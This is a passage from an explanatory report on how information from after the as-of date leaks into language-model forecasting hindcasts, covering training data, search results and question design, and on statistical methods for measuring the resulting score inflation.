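The formula may exaggerate the feedback because it assumes extra labour can fairly easily make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the formula and 0 if no amount of one input can replace another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model, and considers values from 0 to 0.83. If the elasticity is low enough, a fixed supply of computing power eventually stops the acceleration even if α is high.

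Researchers can't estimate either parameter well from the past record because computing power and research labour grew together for most of it. They would need a period in which one grew much faster than the other.

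## How does a language model come to know the outcomes it is asked to predict?

In a hindcast made by people or with equations, hindsight enters through the examiner's choices. A language model may also have learned the outcome. Information from after the as-of date can reach the model through its training text, a search engine or the wording of a question, often with no visible sign in its answer.

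### Later text in the training data

If people wrote about an event before a model's knowledge cutoff, the model may recall what happened. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, then asked them questions from Metaculus tournaments. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100%, and its written reasoning cited parliamentary votes held after the date limit it had been given.

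A model can also learn hints of an outcome from its training text without being able to state the outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains how this happens with share prices. The training text includes both the original news, such as a company's announcement of a loan, and later articles about the sharp rise in the share price that followed. The model learns to associate the two, so it may predict a rise when it reads the announcement even if it doesn't recall the episode.

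*DatedGPT* (2026) measures the combined effect of recall and hints using families of models whose training text ends in successive years. The models predicted stock returns from headlines. In one family, the newest model's predictions returned 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with 28.3 for models whose training text ended the year before the headlines they judged.

Li and colleagues compared 201 questions that resolved before every model's cutoff with 276 that resolved after every model's cutoff. The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. The later questions weren't much harder, since the Metaculus crowd's forecasts from each question's first two weeks scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. The models' advantage on the earlier questions was largest in geopolitics, at 0.111, and smallest in business,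 at 0.010.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested recall directly, using 100 past events for each model from the prediction market Kalshi. The models recalled entertainment events most reliably, but on politics they often recalled nothing or the wrong outcome. Yet models had their largest scoring advantage in politics, possibly because heavy news coverage leaves strong hints even where recall fails. The recall and scoring tests used different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

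Reading a model's reasoning won't reliably reveal whether it used knowledge of the outcome. Li and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning for references to anything after the as-of date, and it found none in over 98% of cases. The models still did much better on the questions they could have seen. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 4% chance to a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024. It reasoned that such ceasefires are rare and suggested a starting point of 10% to 20%, but this doesn't show whether judgement or memory lowered the figure to 4%.

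Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split models' explanations into single claims, checked which ones became public only after the as-of date, and weighted each claim by how much it changed the forecast. The models had no search tool, and all 1,942 questions had resolved before the models' cutoffs. Leaked claims carried between 1.0% and 5.2% of the weight, depending on the model. This probably underestimates what memory contributes, because the method can't count leaked information that the model never writes down.

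### Cutoffs that are only approximate

Evaluators usually try to avoid these problems by asking only about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the cutoff is only approximate, because developers later collect people's ratings of the model's replies to train it further, and those ratings can contain information about newer events.

Paleka and colleagues describe a possible leak of later information into GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of October 2023. By default, the model answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November. The date became public only on 8 November. The researchers caution that they can't confirm a leak, because newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit and the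 model could have guessed the most likely day.

Researchers don't always agree on a model's stated cutoff. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Li and colleagues list June 2024, while Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) use January 2024 in *OracleProto*. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) give July 2024 as OpenAI's date, but they found in their own test that the model's knowledge dropped sharply in September 2023.

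That test has 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, chosen because nobody could have answered them reliably before the events. A statistical method looks for dates when the quality of a model's answers suddenly falls.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Sudden drops in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 |
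| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to know about some events up to about seven months after its stated cutoff. In the other cases, knowledge drops at or before the stated cutoff, but the months after a drop aren't necessarily safe for a hindcast. Claude Sonnet 4's answers averaged 1.25 out of 2 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards, so it still knew much of the news in the middle period.

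The test can also miss a model's knowledge of events if the model refuses to answer questions about them. GPT-4o refused to answer 99% of the questions about events after October 2023. Pęzik and colleagues point out that developers may train a model to refuse questions about events after its declared cutoff, even if its training text covers some of them. The Biden and Xi example would fit this explanation, since GPT-4o answered only after the researchers gave it a later cutoff.

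A model can also have different cutoffs for different sources. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions, from 2016 to 2023, of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages. For each model, they found the month whose versions it predicted best, which they call its effective cutoff. RedPajama, an openly documented model, was trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but it best predicted versions from around 2019.

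Some models matched an older version of Wikipedia than the latest one in their training data because that data also contained older copies. Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a crawl from 2023 still contains many pages that copied Wikipedia years earlier. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data came from before 2023. Software that removes duplicates missed many of these copies because they differed slightly from one another. By contrast, three older models matched Wikipedia as of March 2020, the date of the copy in their training data, because their developers had given that copy triple weight.

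An effective cutoff of 2019 is therefore a poor as-of date. It shows which version of the text dominates, but the training data also includes the 2023 copy, and the model may have learned any fact in it.

Developers can also give a model news after training through a system prompt, which is text they place before every conversation. In 2025 the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Anyone who tested the model through that app would also have given it this news.

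### Search results from later dates

A model with a search tool may find the outcome online, because search engines don't reliably enforce date limits. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this on 393 Metaculus questions, setting the date limit to the day each question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question and had a language model rate how much each page revealed about the outcome.

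On Google, at least one page pointed strongly to the answer for 71% of the questions, and at least one stated it outright for 41%. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. The model's ratings matched those of human reviewers exactly in 76% of cases and were usually close otherwise. A forecaster that reads only ten pages may miss the revealing one, so these figures measure how often the leak is available, not how often a model uses it.

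El Lahib and colleagues found four ways for later information to get past the date limit:

- **Edited pages.** For a question from November 2021 about North Korean missile launches, the search returned a database first published in 2017, which its owners had kept updating with launches up to 2023.
- **Surrounding content.** For the same question, an article from 2016 had a list of related articles beside it, including one about a launch in December 2023.
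- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as its last update said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which answered a 2021 question about whether there would be one by 2024.

Searches with older as-of dates return more leaked information, because site owners have had longer to change their pages. About 46% of Google's results for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. In a test on 93 questions, giving one model pages with strong leaks more than halved its Brier score (lower is better).

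Removing pages that mention later events causes a smaller problem. Paleka and colleagues note that an article removed because of a later update may originally have pointed to the wrong outcome. A forecaster at the time could have read the original version and been misled, but the forecaster in the hindcast never sees it.

Search results can hint at a later event even when none of the pages mention it, because today's search engine ranks old pages partly by what matters now. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, and one of the top results explained the Electoral College, which decides US presidential elections. Few people would have connected it with that date before 6 January 2021, when rioters attacked the Capitol as Congress counted the electoral votes. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's Institute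 of Virology, which became famous only with COVID-19.

A search for "June 18" with an early date limit showed no such pattern. Paleka and colleagues can't prove that later events shaped the rankings, since nobody can rerun the 2018 search engine for comparison. If later events did shape the rankings, checking each page for later facts would not remove the leak.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much leaked search results influence forecasts. They used 827 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, so the models couldn't have remembered the answers. When the models used date-limited search, leaked claims carried 16.7% to 18.5% of the weight in their explanations, compared with 0.6% or less without search. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) therefore checks each page's content in addition to limiting dates, and blocks the web pages that settle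 the questions.

### Questions with only one possible answer

In 2021, a forecaster could reasonably have been unsure whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. Someone given this question in a 2025 test can work out the answer without knowing that she died in 2022. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have recorded a "yes" by 2025, and the question can be in the test only if the answer is "no".

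Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. It also works in the other direction. The question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve by January 2024 only if the answer is "yes". They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial to answer for anyone who knew when they had resolved.

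These shares are small but can matter when models have similar scores. If a forecaster answers 10% of the questions perfectly and averages a Brier score of 0.20 on the rest, its overall score is 0.18. To benefit, the model has to know or guess roughly when the test takes place. A system prompt containing the current date could reveal this.

Recorded dates can also be wrong. Ma and colleagues allow searches up to the day before each question's recorded resolution. One of their 300 questions, about a race in Monaco, had a recorded date later than the first public report of the result. A race report from the last permitted day therefore revealed the answer, although the search tool worked as intended.

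### Questions written from later news

Researchers often need more questions than forecasting platforms provide, so they have a language model write them from news articles. The model works backwards from the events in the articles, which are mostly things that did happen, so the answers tend to be "yes". For example, newspapers report that schools in Nevada are closing, but rarely that schools in Washington are staying open. A forecaster can therefore do well by answering "yes" to strange, detailed questions.

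Paleka and colleagues tested this on Daily Oracle, a dataset that Dai and colleagues generated from daily news. They trained a small language model from 2021 on the earlier questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any articles. It was too old to know the events, and they believe it was too weak to do any real forecasting. They report over 80% accuracy on the yes-or-no questions, where always giving the same answer would score 50%. An appendix instead gives up to 80% for questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%. Either figure means the wording gave away much of the answer. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two platforms where people write the questions, the same kind of model scored only 55% and 59%.

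One generated question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset consists of questions this specific, though they say the judgement is subjective. Some researchers generate altered versions of each question with the opposite answer, which removes the bias towards "yes" but leaves the questions just as specific.

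Writing questions from news also leaves out some questions. If a company closes in early 2025, newspapers soon stop covering it, so nobody writes a question about its third-quarter revenue. That was a fair question in 2024, and the answer turned out to be zero. The dataset therefore contains too few of the collapses that a real forecaster would have had to consider.

*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) still follows this practice, generating 248 of its 345 questions from news and taking the other 97 from Polymarket. Software checks that each question is clear and valid for its date, but a question can pass both checks even if nobody would have thought to ask it without hindsight.

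### Copies of human forecasts

A model can also learn what people predicted. Users of Manifold have been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and many have explained their reasoning in public. Their forecasts may be in a model's training text, or a search may find them.

Forecasts from before the as-of date are not leakage, because anyone could have read them at the time. But a model that has seen them may repeat the crowd's number, which makes it circular to claim that the model "matches the crowd". Market prices from after the as-of date are leakage, and they become more informative as the outcome approaches.

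Models being tested often have the chance to copy human forecasts. Both Li and colleagues and El Lahib and colleagues took all their questions from Metaculus, where people had already forecast the answers. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models the crowd's forecast openly and scoring them on how much they improve on it.

### Which routes can change a ranking

A leak that helps every model equally raises all their scores without changing their ranking. A leak can change the ranking mainly when some models have more access to it than others.

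| Route | Who gets the most help | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Later training text | Models with later cutoffs | Changes scores and rankings |
| Approximate cutoffs | Models whose knowledge runs past the stated date | Changes scores and rankings |
| Search | Models that share a tool get similar help | Mostly changes scores, but also rankings if the tools differ |
| Questions with one possible answer | Any model that notices | Mostly changes scores |
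| Questions written from later news | Any model that notices, especially one trained on similar questions | Mostly changes scores |
| Human forecasts | Models with more access to them | Changes scores and rankings |

Any of these flaws could change how models rank, because models can differ in how well they exploit the same flaw. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that fixing the flaws would weaken any published claim about language models. They argue only that the models could have benefited from the flaws.

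In one comparison, a later training cutoff put the weaker forecaster ahead. Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff they put around the end of that year. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, at about 0.21 against 0.23.

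Chi and colleagues found a larger reversal. They gave seven models the same 120 questions without a search tool, and GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy, at 69.2%. They then removed the 65 questions that opened before GPT-5.4's August 2025 cutoff. On the remaining 55, its accuracy was 52.7%, the lowest of the six models with known cutoffs. These figures imply that it answered about 83% of the removed questions correctly.

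GPT-5.4's last place is less certain than its fall from first, because Chi and colleagues removed different questions for each model and the bottom four were within two points of each other. Some of the removed questions also resolved after the cutoff, so part of GPT-5.4's success on them may come from legitimate knowledge of the months just before.

Ma and colleagues gave four models the same 300 questions twice, once with search results limited only by date and once with a second filter that removed results containing later information. Without the second filter, the models scored 12.65 to 16.35 points higher out of 100, a larger difference than the 11.0 points between the best and worst of 27 set-ups in the main test. Leakage explains only part of the increase, because the second filter also removed legitimate material such as published schedules of future events.

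The ranking also changed. Qwen 3.5 Flash was second of the four models with the second filter and last without it, though the gaps were small compared with the uncertainty. The best and worst models were 4.7 points apart with the filter and 1.4 without it. When models can look up many of the answers, a test may no longer separate better forecasters from worse ones.

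## Can the effect of leaked knowledge on a score be measured?

Evaluators usually look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before its knowledge cutoff with its scores on later ones. They suspect that the model remembered some outcomes if it does much better on the earlier questions, and conclude that leakage made little difference if the scores are similar. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) uses this comparison on 3,000 questions from Polymarket. For each of four Claude models, the average Brier scores on the two groups were within about 0.03 of each other, and Li, Li and Cong concluded that the cutoff had almost no overall effect.

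Zhang and Stadie tried this check on questions whose outcomes could not have been in the models' training data, provided the published cutoffs are right. They scored five leading models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax-M3), each only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after its cutoff. They measured how much each forecast improved on the crowd's Brier score, split each model's questions at the median resolution date, and subtracted the later half's average improvement from the earlier half's.

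Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. Anyone who mistook the dividing date for the cutoff would have concluded that all four benefited from leakage. The fifth, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, and its questions covered the shortest period.

The likely cause is that a model's knowledge of who holds office or which court cases are pending is fresh just after its cutoff and goes stale over the following months, so its forecasts get worse even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie then scored all five models on the same short period, from March to July 2026. MiniMax-M3's gap stayed at 0.017, because its questions had already covered only that period. The other four models' gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.015, with GPT-5.5's falling from 0.061 to 0.008, and none of the five gaps was significant. The size of each gap had depended mainly on the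 length of the period its questions covered. Changes in the mix of questions may also have contributed, but they would mislead the examiner just as much.

### What scores alone can't settle

Let g be the time between the model's cutoff and a question's resolution, negative if the question resolved before the cutoff. Let m(g) be the model's average Brier score on questions at that distance. Zhang and Stadie split it into two parts:

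m(g) = m₀(g) − L(g)

Here m₀ is the honest score, which the same model would have got from legitimate knowledge alone, and L is the improvement due to leakage. They assume that L is zero after the cutoff and never negative before it. They let m₀ vary with g in any way, to account for recency. The inflation, B, is the average of L over the questions that resolved before the cutoff.

After the cutoff, the examiner observes m₀ directly. Before it, the examiner observes only m, and any honest score from m up to 1, the worst possible Brier score, fits the data equally well. Therefore

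0 ≤ B ≤ 1 − (average Brier score before the cutoff)

Every value in this range is possible, and scoring more questions doesn't narrow it. If a model's average Brier score before the cutoff is 0.15, the inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.85. The top of the range is implausible, because it would require the model without leaked knowledge to be almost certain of the wrong answer every time. But even if we assume that model would do at least as well as someone who always says 0.5, the inflation could be as much as 0.10, about eleven times the difference between the best and worst of the four Claude models on Li, Li and Cong's later questions.

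Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) had already argued in *The Memorization Problem* that once a model has seen the outcomes, any forecast it makes could come from either skill or memory. Zhang and Stadie's theorem adds recency as a third factor, which explains why comparing scores before and after the cutoff doesn't solve the problem.

It also means that similar scores on both sides of the cutoff don't show that a test is free of leakage. Li, Li and Cong tested two Qwen models whose training data, they say, ended before either group of questions. Both models scored 0.02 to 0.03 worse on the earlier group, so those questions may have been harder, which could have hidden some leakage in the Claude models. Li, Li and Cong also counted questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025 as later than the cutoff, although they give January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

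*Test of Time* (2025) found the same problem in tests of knowledge. When a language model wrote the questions, the tested models did no worse on questions about papers from after the cutoff than on questions about papers that were provably in the training data.

A model's score can stay steady across periods because its training data included the outcomes from all of them. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models whether 675 cancer drug trials would run to completion. She grouped the trials by when their results appeared, and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked them almost equally well in every group, scoring 0.915, 0.887 and 0.886, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, every trial had finished collecting its main data before the model's cutoff. Given only a description of a trial's design, without its name or number, Claude returned the exact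 eight-digit registry number for 69% of trials. The comparison included no period free of possible leakage, so the steady scores were not evidence against recall.

### How much partial recall is worth

To allow for hints as well as full recall, Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked knowledge moves a forecast part of the way from the honest forecast towards the outcome:

p = (1 − w) × p_honest + w × y

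The outcome y is 1 or 0, and the extraction weight w runs from 0 (no use of leaked knowledge) to 1 (complete recall). The remaining error is 1 − w times the honest error. The Brier score squares the error, so an honest score of b₀ becomes (1 − w)² × b₀. The inflation on that question is

b₀ − (1 − w)² × b₀ = b₀ × w(2 − w)

The table applies this to two events that happened, with w = 0.5.

| | Honest forecast of 0.3 | Honest forecast of 0.9 |
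|---|---|---|
| Forecast with leaked knowledge | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Honest Brier score | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Brier score with leaked knowledge | 0.1225 | 0.0025 |
| Inflation | 0.3675 | 0.0075 |

In both cases, half the recall gives three quarters of the gain from full recall, and even w = 0.3 gives 51% of it. This happens because the error is squared, so the first step towards the truth removes more squared error than the last step of the same size.

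Leaked knowledge raises the score 49 times as much on the surprising event as on the expected one. In a test with ten questions like the surprising one and ninety like the expected one, the ten would account for 84% of the inflation. The share of questions a model has seen is therefore a poor guide to how much its score has risen.

The formula excludes leaked knowledge that misleads, such as an early report that turned out to be false. The extra reward for partial recall applies only to the Brier score. Suppose a programming test is scored by the share of problems solved, and a model reproduces a remembered solution with probability w and otherwise solves the problem without recall with probability p₀. The inflation is then w(1 − p₀), so halving w halves the inflation.

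### Estimating the inflation

To measure how much leaked knowledge inflates a score, an examiner needs outside information about what the score would have been without it. Zhang and Stadie propose two sources of this information, a known cutoff date and another model that has not seen the outcomes.

The benefit of recent training data fades gradually, but knowledge of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden fall in performance there suggests leakage. The examiner compares average scores on questions that resolved just before and just after the cutoff, say within 90 days. Subtracting another model's scores on the same questions helps remove changes in difficulty. The examiner then repeats the calculation at dates that aren't either model's cutoff, where there should be no sudden change. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity.

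The method assumes that performance without leaked knowledge changes smoothly around the cutoff and that the published cutoff date is about right. Even if both are true, the jump in score at the cutoff can understate the effect of leaked knowledge. The training data may contain little text about the last few weeks before the cutoff, so it may not include those outcomes. Some questions that resolve just after the cutoff may also have been nearly decided before it, as when polls point clearly to one winner.

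The jump also measures leakage only near the cutoff. To estimate leakage for earlier questions, the examiner has to extend the trend in scores after the cutoff backwards. Zhang and Stadie tried this for a version of GPT-4o on programming problems, and the estimated inflation ranged from −0.175 to +0.102 depending on the curve and the period they used to fit it.

The examiner can instead use difference-in-differences, which compares the target's change in score with that of a matched control, a model that could not have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the target beats the crowd by 0.05 on the earlier questions and trails it by 0.01 on the later ones, a drop of 0.06. The control trails the crowd by 0.02 and then by 0.06, a drop of 0.04. If recency and question difficulty account for the control's drop, the remaining 0.02 of the target's drop is inflation from leaked knowledge.

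The control can be a worse forecaster than the target, because a constant difference between their scores cancels out. But the comparison works only if, without leakage, both models' scores would change by the same amount between the periods. This is hard to arrange because a control that hasn't seen the outcomes usually has an older cutoff, so its knowledge may already be out of date while the target's is still current.

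The most common mistake is choosing a control model that is too weak. Such a model may use so little recent knowledge that its score barely changes between the periods. The examiner then subtracts almost nothing and counts all of the target's recency effect as leakage, which gives 0.06 in the example instead of 0.02. If the control's performance fades faster than the target's, the examiner subtracts too much, which hides leakage.

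The control may also have a leak of its own. Fezzi shows this with a simple statistical model that can't remember any trial. The model relied on the registry's figure for the number of patients. For a trial that stopped early, this is the number enrolled before it stopped, which partly reveals the outcome. Among the oldest trials, the median was 63 patients for stopped trials and 311 for completed ones. Among the newest, stopped trials had more patients than completed ones, so the clue no longer worked. The model's score fell from 0.789 on the oldest of the three groups of trials to 0.550 on the newest, much more than Claude's. This drop is therefore weak evidence that the newer trials were harder or that Claude's steadier score reflected skill.

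If the difference-in-differences assumptions hold, the examiner can correct the measured Brier score by adding the inflation to it. A score of 0.15 with an inflation of 0.02 becomes a leakage-adjusted score of 0.17. The examiner can't add a jump at the cutoff in this way because it doesn't measure the inflation on questions that resolved much earlier.

### Planting the answers

Zhang and Stadie tested their methods on two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. They trained both copies further on the same 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, mixed with news-style documents about forecasting questions that had resolved before their cutoff of April 2026. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, while the other copy got the same documents with the outcomes removed, so that it gained recent knowledge without the answers.

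The experiment used 988 questions, excluding those the original model already answered correctly and confidently. Each question was randomly assigned 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. The inflation was the difference between the two copies' Brier scores. It was −0.003 with no documents, indistinguishable from zero, and rose with each increase in the number of documents. One document improved the score by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063.

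Zhang and Stadie also used the copies to test the partial-recall formula. They estimated w from how far the forecasts moved towards the outcomes, then predicted the inflation for questions of different difficulty. With 64 documents, the observed inflation rose from 0.010 on the 20% of questions where the clean copy did best to 0.128 on the 20% where it did worst. Across two doses and five difficulty groups, the prediction was within the margin of error in seven of ten cases. It was too high on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had read.

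This evidence for concentration is weaker than it looks, because Zhang and Stadie sorted the questions by the clean copy's actual errors, and a forecast that was nearly right has little room to improve. They also sorted the questions by how uncertain the crowd had been, which doesn't use the outcome. Inflation at the highest dose was then 0.068 in the least uncertain third, 0.068 in the middle third and 0.053 in the most uncertain third, where the formula had predicted 0.127. The crowd's uncertainty is only a rough guide to where a model will be surprised, but an examiner can't use it to find where the inflation is.

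The jump at the pretend cutoff was 0.052 for the copy that had seen the answers and 0.012 for the other, so the method detected the planted leakage. But the true inflation averaged only 0.024 per question. Most of the planted outcomes, 83%, were "no", and the copy that read them became more likely to predict "no" even on questions it had read nothing about. This hurt its forecasts little before the cutoff, when few answers were "yes", but more afterwards, when over a third were. Zhang and Stadie therefore treat a jump as the total effect of contamination at the cutoff, which may include damage to later forecasts.

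The experiment doesn't show that the new methods work better than the old check. A plain comparison of scores before and after the cutoff gave 0.053 for the contaminated copy and 0.001 for the clean one, so it would also have classified both copies correctly. The clean copy had gained recent knowledge, but this didn't produce a false alarm like those for the four leading models. Zhang and Stadie tested the jump method against fading recency in a simulation and got no false alarm, but they had built the simulation to satisfy the method's assumptions.

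The copies also received their documents in a short extra round of training, whereas leaked outcomes usually reach a model during its main training. Published results for Hubble, a set of models whose developers planted test questions and answers in the main training text, show a similar pattern. Including a question 16 times raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and including it 256 times raised it by about 40. These were general knowledge and reasoning questions without dates, so they can't show whether the methods separate leakage from recency.

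### Results for released models

Zhang and Stadie looked for a jump at the published cutoffs of four released models, with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 for comparison. In the table, a positive jump is in the direction leakage would cause. The last column gives the size of jump that the test would have had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Model | Cutoff | Jump at its cutoff | Detectable jump |
|---|---|---|---|
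| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | +0.022 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | +0.034 | 0.053 |

None of the jumps was significant. But both comparison models have a cutoff of January 2026, so they could have been trained on the same outcomes as the models under test. Subtracting their scores may have removed some of the effect of leakage along with the changes in difficulty.

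GPT-5.5 could be compared more cleanly, using forecasts that models submitted to ForecastBench before the questions resolved. These forecasts can't contain leaked outcomes, and they include some from two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5.5's advantage over them fell by 0.078 at its cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). This is the only significant sign of leakage that Zhang and Stadie found in a current model's forecasts.

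The result held up with different windows, at 0.087 for 60 days on either side of the cutoff and 0.061 for 120 days. But only 60 of the questions in the main comparison resolved before the cutoff, against 339 after it. The method also found jumps of up to 0.048 at dates that weren't a cutoff, including a significant one of 0.030 in April 2026. GPT-5.5's jump is larger than all of these, so leakage is the most likely explanation, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Zhang and Stadie call the jump a "boundary leakage signature" and make no claim about the model's overall ability.

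They also used the matched-model method on five models, comparing their scores before and after July 2025 and subtracting the change in GPT-5's. Qwen3.5, their main target, scored 0.060 better on the earlier questions. Subtracting GPT-5's change reduced this gap to 0.020, and none of the five models had a significantly positive result. When they deliberately used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control, the estimate for Qwen3.5 rose to 0.055. This increase is an example of the weak-control error, although the estimate is too imprecise to be significant.

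GPT-5 wasn't a perfect control either. On questions that neither model could have seen, Qwen3.5's advantage over GPT-5 shrank by about 0.015 a month. The two groups of questions were about 9.5 months apart on average, so the trend, if constant, would add about 0.14 to the estimate, seven times the estimate itself. Zhang and Stadie measured the trend only from late February 2026, so they use just its direction. That direction suggests that the method was more likely to overstate leakage in Qwen3.5 than to miss it.

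Two of the other models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, had significantly negative results, as if leakage had made their forecasts worse. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to the control overcorrecting. If so, the control could also have hidden real leakage.

Zhang and Stadie's methods did find leakage where other evidence had already pointed to it. On LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming contest problems, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 9 percentage points higher on problems from just before their cutoffs than on problems from just after, relative to newer models. The same test gave GPT-5 a significant result of −12 points. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to the newer control models improving more than GPT-5 on later problems, which breaks the assumption that both would change by the same amount.

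A null result from these tests leaves several possibilities open:

- **Small leakage.** The detectable effects ranged from 0.046 to 0.111, while the four Claude models in Li, Li and Cong's test were only 0.009 apart on the later questions. Leakage too small to detect could easily change their order.
- **Leakage on both sides of the dividing date.** Qwen3.5's developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, so the model may have seen outcomes from both before and after July 2025. The test would miss any inflation that was equal in the two periods.
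- **Older leakage.** A model may know little about the weeks before its cutoff but a lot about the previous year, which the jump doesn't measure.
- **Leakage that cancels out.** Some remembered information may mislead the model and offset the benefit of the rest.

Zhang and Stadie give no leakage-adjusted score for any released model. Such a score would require a control model of similar ability whose performance without leaked knowledge changes in the same way, and they say a suitable pair of models is still needed.

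### Other ways to look for leakage

Another way to measure how much leakage inflates a score is to compare models whose training text ends at different dates. In the stock-return test in *DatedGPT*, a second model family, PIT-4B, also did better when trained on later text, with returns rising from 29.6 to 32.7 hundredths of a percent. ChronoGPT, a weaker family, showed no such increase, so the effect of leakage seems to depend on the model.

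*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the bias from leaked knowledge was modest in its own test on stock returns. Its date-limited model earned about as much for the risk taken as leading ordinary models did.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) recommends comparing a date-limited model with an ordinary one of similar size, such as Llama 3.2 3B, and presents the result as a conservative lower bound. The weak-control problem is a reason to doubt this, because the ordinary model may be better at the task, and a single comparison can't separate that from leakage. Date-limited models are also far smaller than the leading ones, so the score inflation measured with them may not be the same size in leading models.

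*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* tests recall directly by giving Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name and a date and asking whether the share price went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. The combined probability the model gives to "up" and "down" measures how strongly it seems to remember the day. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after news of a large government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

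They then found that the model's forecasts from news headlines were more accurate for the days it seemed to remember. A one-standard-deviation increase in the recall measure strengthened the link between forecasts and returns by about a third. The effect disappeared for dates after the model's training cutoff. This test can show that a set of forecasts is contaminated, but it doesn't produce a corrected score.

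Related methods use a model's probabilities to estimate whether a particular text was in its training data. In *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), Roy, Misra and colleagues tested five such methods on seven models and about 43,000 financial prompts. The methods scored up to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance, at identifying which models had a given date in their training data, but mostly by detecting differences between the models themselves. When the researchers put each model's results on a common scale, the scores fell to between 0.487 and 0.537. They withdrew their earlier claim that filtering out suspect forecasts improved investment returns.

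Zhang and Stadie reworded each question several ways and looked for a statistical pattern that partial recall should leave in the forecasts. This method worked on the planted documents after they carefully adjusted for overconfidence. On real questions, the result depended on which of two standard adjustments they used, so they consider the method suggestive at best.

Fezzi compared models with different cutoffs, much as the matched-model method does. If Claude Opus 5.5 owed its lead over GPT-5.5 to memory, the lead should have been largest on trials that ended between the two models' cutoffs, since only Claude could have seen those results. The lead was 0.010 on 93 such trials and 0.237 on 43 later trials that neither model could have seen. Fezzi takes this as evidence that memory doesn't explain the differences between the models.

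Under Zhang and Stadie's rules, a significantly negative estimate like this one means either the control failed or the leaked knowledge misled the model. The estimate could also be due to chance, because only nine of the 43 later trials had stopped early, and the ranking depends on telling those nine from the rest. Fezzi also thinks the large lead on these trials is probably partly noise.

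## Can a test be built that keeps later information out?

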